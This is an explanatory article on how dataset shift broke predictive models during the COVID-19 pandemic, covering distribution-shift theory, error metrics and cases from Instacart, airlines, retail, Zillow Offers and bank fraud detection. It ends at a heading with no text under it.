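# How predictive models failed during the COVID-19 pandemic

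## What prediction models assume, and what the pandemic changed

A predictive model is a rule, fitted by computer to past cases, that uses the known facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known. Supermarkets use such models to decide how much bread to order, grid operators to schedule power stations, banks to flag suspicious card payments, and hospitals to spot patients whose condition may be worsening. In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped, travelled, worked and sought medical care, and many of these models lost accuracy within weeks. Over the same months researchers rushed to build hundreds of models for COVID-19 itself, and reviewers judged most of them unreliable.

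### How training works

Take a supermarket chain that wants to forecast tomorrow's bread sales. For each past day its records hold some inputs (the weekday, the weather, last week's sales) and an outcome, the number of loaves customers bought. Statisticians write the inputs as X and the outcome as Y. Training starts with a rule f that contains adjustable numbers, and with a loss function l, which scores how bad the prediction f(x) is when the truth turns out to be y. The computer then adjusts the numbers until the average score over the n past cases is as small as it can make it:

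(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + l(f(x₂), y₂) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

This average is usually called the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses it in place of what the supermarket cares about, the average loss over all the cases the model will ever be used on. The formula includes only data up to day n, so the substitution works only if future cases come from the same source as past ones.

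Developers normally test a finished model on records that they held back from training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its data, but it cannot expose a later change in conditions, because the held-back records come from the same past as the training data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". On the first day of a lockdown, for example, a model still produces a forecast in the usual format, with no warning that conditions have changed.

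Dataset shift is the general term for any mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is now applied to. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) argued for the term in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because researchers had been using half a dozen names for the same concept and sometimes applied the same name to different concepts.

### February to May 2020

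Air travel fell earliest and most. Domestic traffic in China was 85% below the previous year's level in February 2020, according to IATA (2020), the airlines' trade association. International traffic worldwide was down 58.1% in March and 98.4% in April, and by the first week of April governments in three quarters of the markets that IATA tracks had banned entry completely. Total traffic, including domestic flights, was down 94.3% in April from a year earlier, the largest fall in a series that goes back to 1990, and down 91.3% in May.

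The pandemic changed sales differently across types of shop and from month to month. The British government imposed restrictions on 23 March. Supermarket sales volumes rose 10.4% that month because of panic buying, then fell 2.8% in April, according to Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Clothing stores lost 34.9% of their volume in March and half of what remained in April, when fuel sales also fell 52.0%. A supermarket that refitted its forecasts to March sales would therefore have overestimated demand in April.

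The online share of British retail spending took seven years to climb from 9% to 19%, then four months to reach 33% in May 2020. Part of that jump occurred because total spending fell, as Martin (2020) pointed out in *Shopping may never be the same again*.

Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues (2020) surveyed 75,000 people in the United States between April and July for *COVID-19 and Remote Work*. About half of those with a job before the pandemic were working from home, and 33.0% had recently switched from commuting.

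*The Impact Of The COVID-19 Pandemic On Hospital Admissions* (Birkmeyer, Barnato and colleagues, 2020) found that medical admissions for illnesses other than COVID-19 at 201 US hospitals were 42.8% lower in April than in February, after adjustment for the season. Admissions fell by 68.6% for asthma and chronic lung disease and by 24.7% for stroke. Prediction models used in those hospitals were therefore applied to a different mix of patients, as well as fewer of them.

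Some of these changes were transient and later reversed, wholly or in part. Dey, in *Teleworking and lost work during the pandemic*, used survey questions that began in May 2020 and reported that 33% of US workers teleworked because of the pandemic. By April 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 7.7%, though that count excludes people who had come to work from home for other reasons. In Turin, according to *After the first wave and beyond lockdown*, emergency-department admissions for other illnesses fell 39.5% at the peak of the first wave and were still down 12.2% late that summer. But the shift to online shopping lasted. Online sales made up 16.1% of US retail sales in the second quarter of 2020, according to the Census Bureau (2020), and about 17.9% ($347.3 billion of $1,941.9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).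 Nobody refitting a model in April 2020 could have known which of these changes would last.

### Three ways the data can change

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is P(X) × P(Y|X), and either factor can change.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays as it was: the model meets a new mix of cases, each of which behaves as before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift.)

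The pattern can also be split into P(Y) × P(X|Y), which is natural when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic can make influenza five times more common without changing how likely people with influenza are to cough, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Textbooks call this kind of change in the outcome's frequency "label shift" or "prior probability shift."

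A hypothetical clinic uses a model to predict whether patients will keep their appointments. In its records, 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of those over 60 attended, so the model predicts attendance for everybody. It is wrong for 5% of the younger group and 20% of the older group. If 80% of patients are younger and 20% are older, its overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the mix becomes half and half, the error rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the attendance rate within each age group does not. Retraining would not reduce the error here, because attendance is still the best prediction for both groups.

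Now suppose the mix is back at 80/20 but the link changes, so that under a lockdown only 40% of the younger patients attend. The model still predicts that they will, so it is wrong for 60% of them, and its overall error is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Sorting or reweighting the old records won't help, because every record of a younger patient dates from a time when 95% attended, and a model refitted to them will still predict attendance. Refitting to a few weeks of new records would reverse the prediction for that group and cut the error to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. That is still far above the old 8%, because lockdown has made these patients harder to predict, which retraining can't change.

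The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight every old record by the ratio of new P(x) to old P(x) and fit the model again. If the over-60s go from 20% of patients to 50%, each of their records counts 2.5 times and each younger patient's record 0.625 times. Reweighting helps when a model is too simple to fit both groups well and has to compromise between them. Its main advantage is that it needs only the new inputs, so there is no wait for outcomes. It fails when the new data include an input that the old data never contained, because the ratio then divides by zero. A model of bread sales, for example, has no 2019 records from a national lockdown to reweight.

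When the outcome's frequency changes, the weights are instead the new P(y) divided by the old P(y). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a way to estimate the new frequency before any outcomes arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a diagnostic model flags 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of those who do not, and that it now flags 24% of everyone. If p is the new frequency, then 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, which gives p = 20%. The calculation is valid only if sick people still look the way sick people used to. If they do, a small repair can be enough. In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest recalibrating a clinical model when the incidence of a disease changes, which means adjusting its predicted risks to the new rate. When doctors adopt a new treatment, they suggest retraining on later data.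 For unexpected events such as a new disease, they also list temporary deactivation, giving as an example Google Flu Trends, a tool for estimating influenza in the US that completely missed the 2009 pandemic.

When concept drift occurs, modelers usually have to collect new outcome data and retrain the model. If the relationship between the inputs and the outcome is changing slowly, a few updates on recent data may be enough.

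The kinds of shift are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, 8.9% to 10.2% of those admitted for illnesses other than COVID-19 died within 30 days during 2019. The rate reached 13.5% in April 2020, according to *Hospitalizations and Mortality From Non–SARS-CoV-2 Causes Among Medicare Beneficiaries at US Hospitals*. This could be a plain change in P(Y), or the death rate could have risen because people with milder illness stayed at home, which changed the mix of patients. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes an extra assumption in its definition of covariate shift because the two notions can overlap. If the mix of patients did change, the kind of shift a model faced would depend partly on what its builders chose to record. A model whose inputs capture how ill each patient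 is would face covariate shift, while one without such inputs would face concept drift, since patients of the same age and diagnosis would now be dying more often.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought the case where P(X) and P(Y|X) both change was rare and impossible to solve. The pandemic caused it in ordinary businesses. Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, studied a large airline's booking requests and found more solo travellers, more one-way trips and more bookings close to departure. The probability that a given type of customer would buy an extra had also changed. They could detect the new mix of customers from inputs alone, but they needed purchase records from after the pandemic began to detect the changed buying habits.

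The split between covariate shift and concept drift may not always make sense. If a kind of input never occurred before, there is no old P(Y|X) to compare with the new one, so the usual measure of concept drift is undefined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pair new inputs with old ones and compare outcomes within the pairs. This makes drift measurable, but it cannot provide past outcomes for the new inputs.

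### Measuring how wrong a model is

Six measures recur in the records of what happened. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) | Average size of a forecast's error, as a percentage of the true value | Forecasts of 120 and 190 loaves, against sales of 100 and 200, miss by 20% and 5%: MAPE is 12.5% |
| RMSE (root mean squared error) | Square root of the average squared error, in the outcome's own units | The same misses, 20 and 10 loaves, give √250, about 15.8 loaves |
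| AUROC (also AUC or C index) | Chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above one without it | 0.80 means the right order in 80 pairs out of 100; guessing scores 0.5 |
| Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) | Share of alarms that are correct | 20 correct alarms in 100: 20% |
| AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) | Precision averaged over alarm settings, from those that catch few cases to those that catch all | If 2% of people have the outcome, guessing scores about 0.02 |
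| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed rates | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 15 have the outcome: the model's risks are too low |

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) makes a collapse in demand look far worse than an equally large surge. A shop that forecasts sales of 100 coats and sells 5 has an error of 1,900%, whereas one that forecasts 5 and sells 100 has an error of 95%. Root mean square error (RMSE) treats both misses equally, but it is measured in units such as loaves or megawatts, so it can't be used to compare products.

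A model's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common the outcome is. The invented diagnostic model from earlier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people of whom 20% are sick, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, a precision of 67%. If only 2% are sick, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and precision drops to 14%. AUROC is the same in both cases because the model ranks sick people against healthy ones equally well. AUPR falls along with precision, so it is the better guide when the outcome is rare. Calibration can fail separately. If everyone's true risk doubles, the model ranks people as well as before, but its predicted risks are half what they should be.

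A collapse in AUROC means that more than the base rate has changed. Garg and colleagues report that one of the airline's deployed models, which predicted purchases of extras such as seat selection, dropped from 75% in training to 50% afterwards. Their plot tracks AUROC, and an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The model had passed repeated checks on held-out parts of the old data.

### Overtaken models and badly built ones

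Moreno-Torres and colleagues identify a changing environment and sample selection bias as the two main causes of dataset shift. In sample selection bias, developers gather training data that never represented the people the model would serve. Both causes make the pattern in the training data differ from the pattern where the model is used, but they are different failures for anyone responsible for a model.

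Some prediction models worked until conditions changed. Their users could measure accuracy before and after the change, and could adapt the models, retrain them, suspend them or wait for people's old habits to return. The University of Michigan's hospital faced that choice with its sepsis alerts in April 2020 and switched them off.

A badly built model never had the accuracy its developers reported. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example from well before the pandemic, in which a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly using differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormones and diet. That model would have failed even if conditions had stayed the same, and more samples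 from students would not have fixed it. Reviewers repeatedly found similar faults in the new COVID-19 models.

A model can be both poor and out of date. A sound model built in March 2020 might have been out of date by the autumn, and an old model might have been poor for years before the pandemic led anyone to check. A low score in April 2020 is evidence that the pandemic made a model worse only if someone had measured the same model in the same place before the pandemic.

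## Demand and supply-chain forecasts: measuring the size of the break

In March 2020, forecasters needed to know how inaccurate their models had become, whether the predictions were too high or too low, and what the errors cost. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, measured the accuracy of one of its models both before and after the pandemic began.

### Instacart and the empty shelves

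Instacart pays people, called shoppers, to collect customers' orders from ordinary supermarkets. It doesn't own the stock, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given store. Shoppers mark each item "found" or "not found", and Instacart uses those marks to train and check the model. The marks arrive as soon as a shopper has looked for the item, so there is hardly any label delay (the wait between making a prediction and learning whether it was right).

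Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that this model's accuracy, as measured by Instacart, fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. By June it had recovered to about 85%, according to an Instacart graph. Misses rose from 7 in 100 to 39 in 100, then fell to about 15, still about twice the old rate.

It isn't entirely clear what these figures measure. Vanian says the metric evaluates "how many items are found at a store". If it is the share of ordered items that shoppers found, it falls when shelves are empty as well as when predictions are bad, because customers can order toilet paper even when the model correctly marks it as unlikely to be in stock. Some of the 32-point fall may therefore be due to empty shelves. Instacart later wrote in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that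 the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened, so the model did get worse, but the company gave no figure for the gap.

Others repeated the story without that doubt. In *How COVID-19 has infected AI models*, a post on the blog of Domino, which sells software for managing models, Deshpande (2020) wrote that Instacart's model "usually enjoyed a 93 percent accuracy rate" but left out the recovery to 85%. He also claimed that no model had predicted the April 2020 collapse in air travel, without naming a model that had tried.

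Instacart's model was too optimistic because it had learned from weeks in which people bought toilet paper only occasionally, but the size of its error is less clear. Instacart (2020) reported three years of projected growth in 30 days, and the new customers were buying from the same shelves as everyone else, which added to the shortages. The share of orders that customers lost because items were out of stock rose sharply, but the company's chart of this has no usable numbers. Instacart also found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to order again as those whose shoppers found little.

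The engineers responded by training the model on at most ten days of shoppers' marks instead of several weeks. Ten days after the break, a five-week window, for example, would contain less than a third of its data from the new conditions, while a ten-day window would contain only new data. But the shorter window leaves few or no marks for rarely bought products. Instacart also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. The published figures don't show how much of the recovery these changes produced, since the first wave of stockpiling was also passing.

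A quicker repair is to raise the score a product needs to be offered, without changing the model. Suppose the app offers every product with a score above 0.6, and products with that score are now found only a third of the time. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 hides them immediately. The scores are still wrong, but they lead fewer customers to order missing products. The app also hides some products that are on the shelf, however. Instacart has since built a system that lets it set separate cut-offs for each retailer, location and product category while the model catches up.

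Instacart's later redesign, described in a second post, does not rely on a single time window. A baseline estimates how often shoppers normally find an item, using 7 to 180 days of records. A week of records from one store may be enough for organic bananas, while an obscure product may need half a year of records from the whole country. A second model estimates how far the past 12 hours to 30 days have departed from that baseline. A third part uses the latest sighting, but only about 1% of items have one recent enough.

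### Which airline customers had changed

Garg and colleagues investigated why the score of the airline model that predicted purchases of extras had dropped from 75% to 50%. The training data ran from March to December 2019, and they tracked the score from January 2020 to April 2021. Models usually score a little lower on new data than in training, so the pandemic may not account for all 25 points, but a well-tested model doesn't normally drop that far.

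One input was already suspect, as the number of days between the booking request and departure had shrunk. The researchers used one method to look for a new mix of customers and another to check whether customers of the same kind were also buying differently.

The first method, a subset scan, uses only inputs. It calculates how unusual each new value would have been among the old ones. If nothing has changed, about 5% of new values should be as extreme as the most extreme 5% of old ones. The scan searches for groups of bookings where the share of extreme values is far higher than expected. An airline could run it within days, but it can miss changes. On simulated bookings, it flagged 26% of the new cases but missed those around the new peak, because the training data had contained a few like them.

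The second method, a causal forest, treats the pandemic like a medical treatment. It compares similar bookings from before and after March 2020 and estimates how much the probability of a purchase changed for each kind of booking. It was given post-break purchases from March to August 2020, then tested on September.

Both methods found changes in all five inputs. One was flight length, which the authors thought fell because the airline had chosen to run shorter routes. That would mean the airline caused part of the shift in its own data. The authors suggested three repairs: reweighting the old records, building a separate model for each changed group, or using rules written by people who know the business. They hadn't yet tested these repairs, and they didn't estimate how much revenue the bad predictions cost.

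### Accounts without error figures

Press reports from that spring are vivid but contain fewer measurements. The best evidence in Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (MIT Technology Review, May 2020) is a record of Amazon searches from Nozzle, a consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising. In less than a week at the end of February, products related to COVID-19 took over the top ten search terms, first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the US, displacing phone cases, chargers and Lego.

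That is a real count, and a seller could have watched it in real time and guessed that sales forecasts were about to go wrong. But it measures P(X), the mix of things people were looking for, not any model's error. For broken models the article relies on Pactera Edge, which declared that "automation is in tailspin". Pactera Edge is an AI consultancy, so it has a commercial reason to focus on failures. The Batch, a newsletter that summarised the article, mentions a Pactera Edge client whose inventory system broke under bulk orders, but neither the client's name nor the size of the error is public. Other people told Heaven that their systems were just about holding up with some manual correction.

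Managers who ran forecasts for their own companies provide better evidence, though they didn't give error figures either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* interviews several of them. One said that his company's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Companies put their demand models on hold and used moving averages or looked at what they had shipped the day before. At 84.51°, the analytics company owned by the supermarket group Kroger, managers who used to want monthly or quarterly reports now wanted them weekly or daily. Lydia Hassell, who oversees more than 100,000 demand models at the clothing company Hanesbrands, kept hers running and checked the list of outliers weekly instead of monthly. A consumer-goods company used models it had built for hurricanes. None of the managers reported whether the simple methods were more accurate than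 the models they replaced.

The sales data can be a problem as well as the model. A clothes shop that is closed for eight weeks records no sales, and a supermarket that has run out of flour records no flour sales. In both cases, the sales figures understate how much people wanted to buy, so a model that treats sales as demand will underestimate demand for both clothes and flour.

Hoda, Singh and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC studied weekly fuel sales at more than 1,000 stores belonging to an American retailer in *Consumer Demand Modeling During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They had only about a year and a half of data, too little for the usual seasonal forecasting method, so they expressed each store's sales as a ratio to the same week in 2019 to remove seasonal effects. In their model, demand fell by 1 to 1.5% for every 1% rise in an index of time spent at home. Higher case numbers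 also reduced demand, but in the best fit the effect of a given number of cases shrank by about 11% a week, halving in roughly six weeks.

If that estimate is right, the link between infections and fuel sales was changing throughout 2020, and a model fitted in April would have predicted too large a fall in sales during a second wave. The paper doesn't report how wrong the retailer's old forecasts had been, and its damping rate was chosen by trying several on limited data, so I would treat the six-week figure as rough.

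### How an error grows along a supply chain

A forecast error in a shop becomes a larger error for its supplier, even when everyone follows a sensible rule. Suppose a shop keeps enough stock for two weeks of expected sales and expects next week's sales to equal last week's. It normally sells 100 units a week, so it holds 200 and orders 100 each week.

A shop usually sells 100 units a week, expects each week's sales to repeat, and keeps two weeks of expected sales in stock. One week customers buy 150 units, leaving 50. The shop now needs 300 in stock, so it orders 250. A 50% rise in sales has produced a 150% rise in orders. The next week sales return to 100, leaving the shop with the 200 units it needs, and it orders nothing. Each week's order equals that week's sales plus twice the change in sales since the week before.

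The shop's wholesaler follows the same rule, but it sees the shop's orders, not the shop's customers. This example assumes that deliveries are immediate and that nobody returns goods.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Surge | 150 | 250 | 550 |
| 1 week later | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 0 |
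| 4 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The factory receives an order for 550 units and then no orders for four weeks, although customers changed their buying for only one week. Operations researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. In the surge week, the shop's forecast is off by 33% of actual demand and the wholesaler's by 60%. A week later, the wholesaler expects an order of 250 units and gets none. MAPE can't be calculated for that week because it would require dividing by zero.

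A forecast that adjusted more slowly would have reduced the swing in orders. If the shop had used the average of the past ten weeks, its forecast would have risen only to 105 and its order to 160, and the following week it would have ordered 100. But if customers had gone on buying 150 a week, the same shop would have underestimated demand for ten weeks, while a shop that copied last week's sales would have been right from the second week. By using a ten-day window, Instacart bet that recent conditions would last at least a little longer. That bet is riskier for a company that has to order goods months ahead. The next sections return to the choice of window, for which electricity companies have much better measurements.

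### The return to normal

Some of the costliest errors came after the first shock, when habits began to change back. In June 2022 Target, a large American retail chain, announced that it would cut prices and cancel orders to get rid of excess stock. It had too many bulky goods, such as televisions and kitchen appliances, that people had bought heavily earlier in the pandemic. This resembles the shop in the example, but the amount of excess stock doesn't measure forecast error, because goods delayed at ports for months would also add to it.

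Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, using algorithms to set the price. It stopped buying early in the pandemic and had resumed in all its markets by August 2020. House prices then rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the largest one-year increase in the history of the Case-Shiller index (Carlson, 2021, *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*).

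Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it resold. On its November 2021 investor call, it reported a gain of 5.76% for the second quarter and an expected loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth (Zillow, 2021). Its forecasts had been wrong "in both directions". Prices first rose faster than it expected, so it resold homes at a profit, but later it paid more for homes than it could get back.

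If an algorithm values homes too low, owners refuse its offers and the company buys less, but if it values them too high, owners accept and the company overpays. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it was buying most heavily while its prices were too high. The market was also cooling. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America figures showing that sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, and that this growth later shrank to about 3%. The 48% was partly due to lockdowns, which had frozen much of the market in May 2020, so a model that took the growth rate at face value would have overestimated how strong the market was.

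On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts and blamed a shortage of renovation capacity. On 2 November its board closed the home-buying business. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible", as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). He cut about a quarter of the workforce.

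Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) puts the write-down at $407.9 million, which the company attributes to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than it now expected to sell them for. Severance and other costs of shutting down the business added $71.2 million. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) puts the total loss at $880 million and the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest. That is about 6% of the average sale price of $387,600.

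### Rival explanations for Zillow's losses

Zillow said the pandemic made prices impossible to forecast, and some outsiders agreed. "COVID broke our models," said Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research firm Zonda, in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021). In its annual report, Zillow also cited labour shortages and supply problems. These would have made forecasting harder too, because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead for homes that waited longer for repairs.

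A second explanation would apply in any year. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied such businesses before Zillow's collapse, using data from 2013 to 2018. They argue that an algorithm can't detect noisy neighbours or damp, so it offers the same price for a good house and a flawed one that look alike in the records. The owner of the good house turns the offer down and the owner of the flawed one accepts it, which economists call adverse selection.

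Automated home buying depends on pricing errors averaging out. The Zestimate, the public version of Zillow's valuation model, had a median error of 7.26% on homes that weren't for sale. A business that needed to stay within two points of breaking even could withstand errors of that size if it overpaid for some homes and underpaid for others by similar amounts. Adverse selection prevents this because owners turn down offers that are too low. A wrong forecast for the whole market also prevents it, because every valuation is then wrong in the same direction.

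Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, thought Zillow had made the problem worse. He said the company entered the market late, bought unusual homes that are hard to value, and bid more for ordinary ones than its own model predicted they were worth (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*).

Investors suing Zillow make a more specific version of that last charge. They allege that the algorithm at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. Zillow then allegedly started "Project Ketchup", in which people added 4 to 8 percentage points to the algorithm's offers to buy more homes. That range comes from the case summary in Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*.

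If the allegation is true, most of the loss may not have been a forecasting failure. Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% per home, and the alleged additions were about the same size. Without them, the algorithm's own prices would have roughly broken even, assuming the additions applied to most of the homes. The additions can't explain the second-quarter profit, because by the investors' own account the algorithm's estimates were too low then. I think those low estimates were probably a real failure to keep up with the market, but the cause of the later loss is still in dispute.

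A federal judge let most of the claims against Zillow go ahead in December 2022, according to Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. That ruling did not decide whether the claims were true. The U.S. Supreme Court turned down Zillow's petition on 5 October 2026 in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. The useful evidence would be a list of homes showing the price the algorithm recommended, the price Zillow paid and the final sale price.

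## Fraud and credit models: judging a model when the true outcomes arrive late

A bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent and up to two years to learn that a loan was bad, whereas Instacart learned whether a forecast was right as soon as a shopper reached the shelf. In spring 2020, banks had to judge their models before they had most of this evidence.

### How a fraud model scores a payment

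A fraud model gives each card payment a risk score, and the bank blocks or queries payments that score above a threshold. Feedzai, a company that sells such models to banks, illustrates the method with two 35-year-old men in Oakland, California. Allan usually spends $1,000 a week and Bob spends $500. When each spends $1,000 in a week, the model raises no alert for Allan but several for Bob. The extra $500 alone doesn't prove fraud, since Bob may have had to replace a broken dishwasher, so the model also uses other signs, such as several similar payments in quick succession, a shop with a record of fraud, or purchases at hours when Bob is usually asleep.

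Lockdown made honest customers show many of these signs at once. Suppose Bob starts working from home. He now buys his groceries online, orders twice as much, pays at eleven in the morning and buys a desk from a seller he has never used. FF News' *Cracking or coping?* describes an 81-year-old's account that suddenly starts buying from iTunes, with no earlier online purchases, as an obvious red flag. But in 2020 many people began buying groceries online for the first time. First online purchases therefore became more common (covariate shift) and a weaker sign of fraud (concept drift).

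Some of the resulting false alarms would have faded without any retraining, because Feedzai compares a card's latest spending with its average over six or eight weeks. If a customer's weekly spending rises permanently from $500 to $1,000, the first $1,000 week is twice the eight-week average. By the fifth week the average has risen to $750, so the customer's spending is only a third above it, and by the ninth week it looks normal again. The general rules that the model learned in training don't adjust this way. If it learned that online payments are riskier than payments in shops, it will keep giving higher risk scores to everyone who has moved online.

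### Label delay

Banks learn about many frauds only when a customer notices a strange payment and disputes it. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) observes that researchers mostly diagnose drift in fraud data after the error rate has risen. Because the error rate depends on disputes, that diagnosis comes late. Loan outcomes take much longer to arrive. Conventional American credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next eight quarters, according to *Credit Scores* (2024). The results for scores issued in April 2020 were therefore not complete until spring 2022.

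By contrast, a bank can count its model's alerts the same day. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 800. The model also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 honest payments, or 4,995 false alarms. If honest customers change their habits and the model flags 1% of their payments, false alarms rise to 9,990. The model still catches 800 frauds, but its precision falls from 13.8% to 7.4%.

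At first the bank knows only that alerts have risen from 5,795 to 10,790, and other causes could produce the same total. This table adds two more invented cases.

| What happened | Frauds attempted | Frauds caught | False alarms | Total alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 | 13.8% |
| Honest customers change habits | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7.4% |
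| Fraud rises about sevenfold | 7,283 | 5,826 | 4,964 | 10,790 | 54.0% |
| Criminals find a method the model misses | 1,000 | 400 | 4,995 | 5,395 | 7.4% |

If a bank raised its threshold because alerts had nearly doubled, that would be the right decision in the second row and a serious mistake in the third. The bank can find out which row it is in within days by contacting a sample of the customers whose payments it flagged. FICO, which sells fraud and credit-scoring software, warned in *Top 5 Fraud Manager Considerations During COVID-19* that fraud teams would have fewer staff in the office, so even this check became harder.

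The last row shows the most dangerous case because almost nothing visible changes, with total alerts falling by only 7%. Sampling would show that the bank is catching half as many frauds as before, but criminals might be attempting half as many. Only disputed payments can show whether fraud fell or the model is missing more of it. Hospitals using sepsis models also had alert counts long before they had outcomes.

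### What is known about fraud models in 2020

There are few published measurements of how accurate banks' fraud models were during the pandemic. Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported that machine-learning systems were producing false positives as customers' behaviour changed, and Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new 'normal'* described firms' systems as "swamped" with them. Both accounts fit the second row of the table, but "frazzles" and "swamped" are not measurements of accuracy.

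About three months into the crisis, Feedzai, which sells fraud models, said that its alert rates were flat, that its models caught as much fraud as before and that it hadn't changed any thresholds. It argued that people in lockdown mostly behaved in familiar ways, only less often, and that its models had already learned from surges such as Black Friday. It also said that its models tend to give low fraud scores because nearly all payments are honest, so an unfamiliar kind of purchase would probably get a low score.

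However, Feedzai reported a steep fall in the number of payments while describing both the alert rate and the number of alerts as stable. The same number of alerts is a larger share of fewer payments, so both could not have been stable unless Feedzai defines its alert rate in some other way. Feedzai also said early on that fraud had stayed at the same level, and later reported that fraud rates had risen by 60%. Both statements can be true, because the same amount of fraud produces a higher rate when there are fewer payments. But if fraud rates rose, flat alert rates are weak evidence that the models were unaffected. A model can miss far more fraud while its alerts barely change, as the last row of the table shows.

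Martina King, chief executive of Featurespace, said that the firm's models had "automatically adapted", as quoted in FinTech Global's *Financial frauds and payment trends to look out for right now*. Featurespace also claims that it is "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" for manually retrained models to follow rapid changes in spending. An article in The Paypers, a payments trade publication, blamed merchants' many false positives on tools that relied only on machine learning, and recommended adding human experts. Each account favours a particular kind of product, and none includes figures that an outsider could check. David Bailey, head of payments strategy at the bank Santander, told FF News that his bank had always combined machine learning with human intuition, but didn't describe how its models had performed.

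### Industry fraud figures

Banks' fraud losses offer an indirect check on whether models began to miss more fraud. Losses on British payment cards fell 7% in 2020, to £574.2 million, according to *Fraud – The Facts 2021*, the annual count by the banking trade body UK Finance. Banks stopped another £983 million, or £6.31 of every £10 that criminals attempted to steal. Losses fell again in 2021, to £524.5 million, according to UK Finance, and banks stopped £966 million, according to *APP fraud and mobile banking fraud increased in 2021*. That is about £6.48 of every £10, so there is no sign that defences against card fraud weakened.

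Cases involving lost and stolen cards fell by 30% in 2020, while cases of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online or by phone, rose by 12%. Losses from remote purchase fraud still fell by 4%, which UK Finance takes as evidence that card companies were stopping individual frauds sooner.

These totals reflect other protections, such as one-time passcodes, as well as fraud models, and an annual figure could hide a very bad April. They also don't count false alarms, so we can't use them to tell whether the trade press or the vendors were right. And they leave out scams in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves, which cost British customers £479 million in 2020. At most, I think the totals suggest that the main damage to card-fraud models, if there was much, was probably extra false alarms rather than missed fraud.

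### A fraud model tested on later payments

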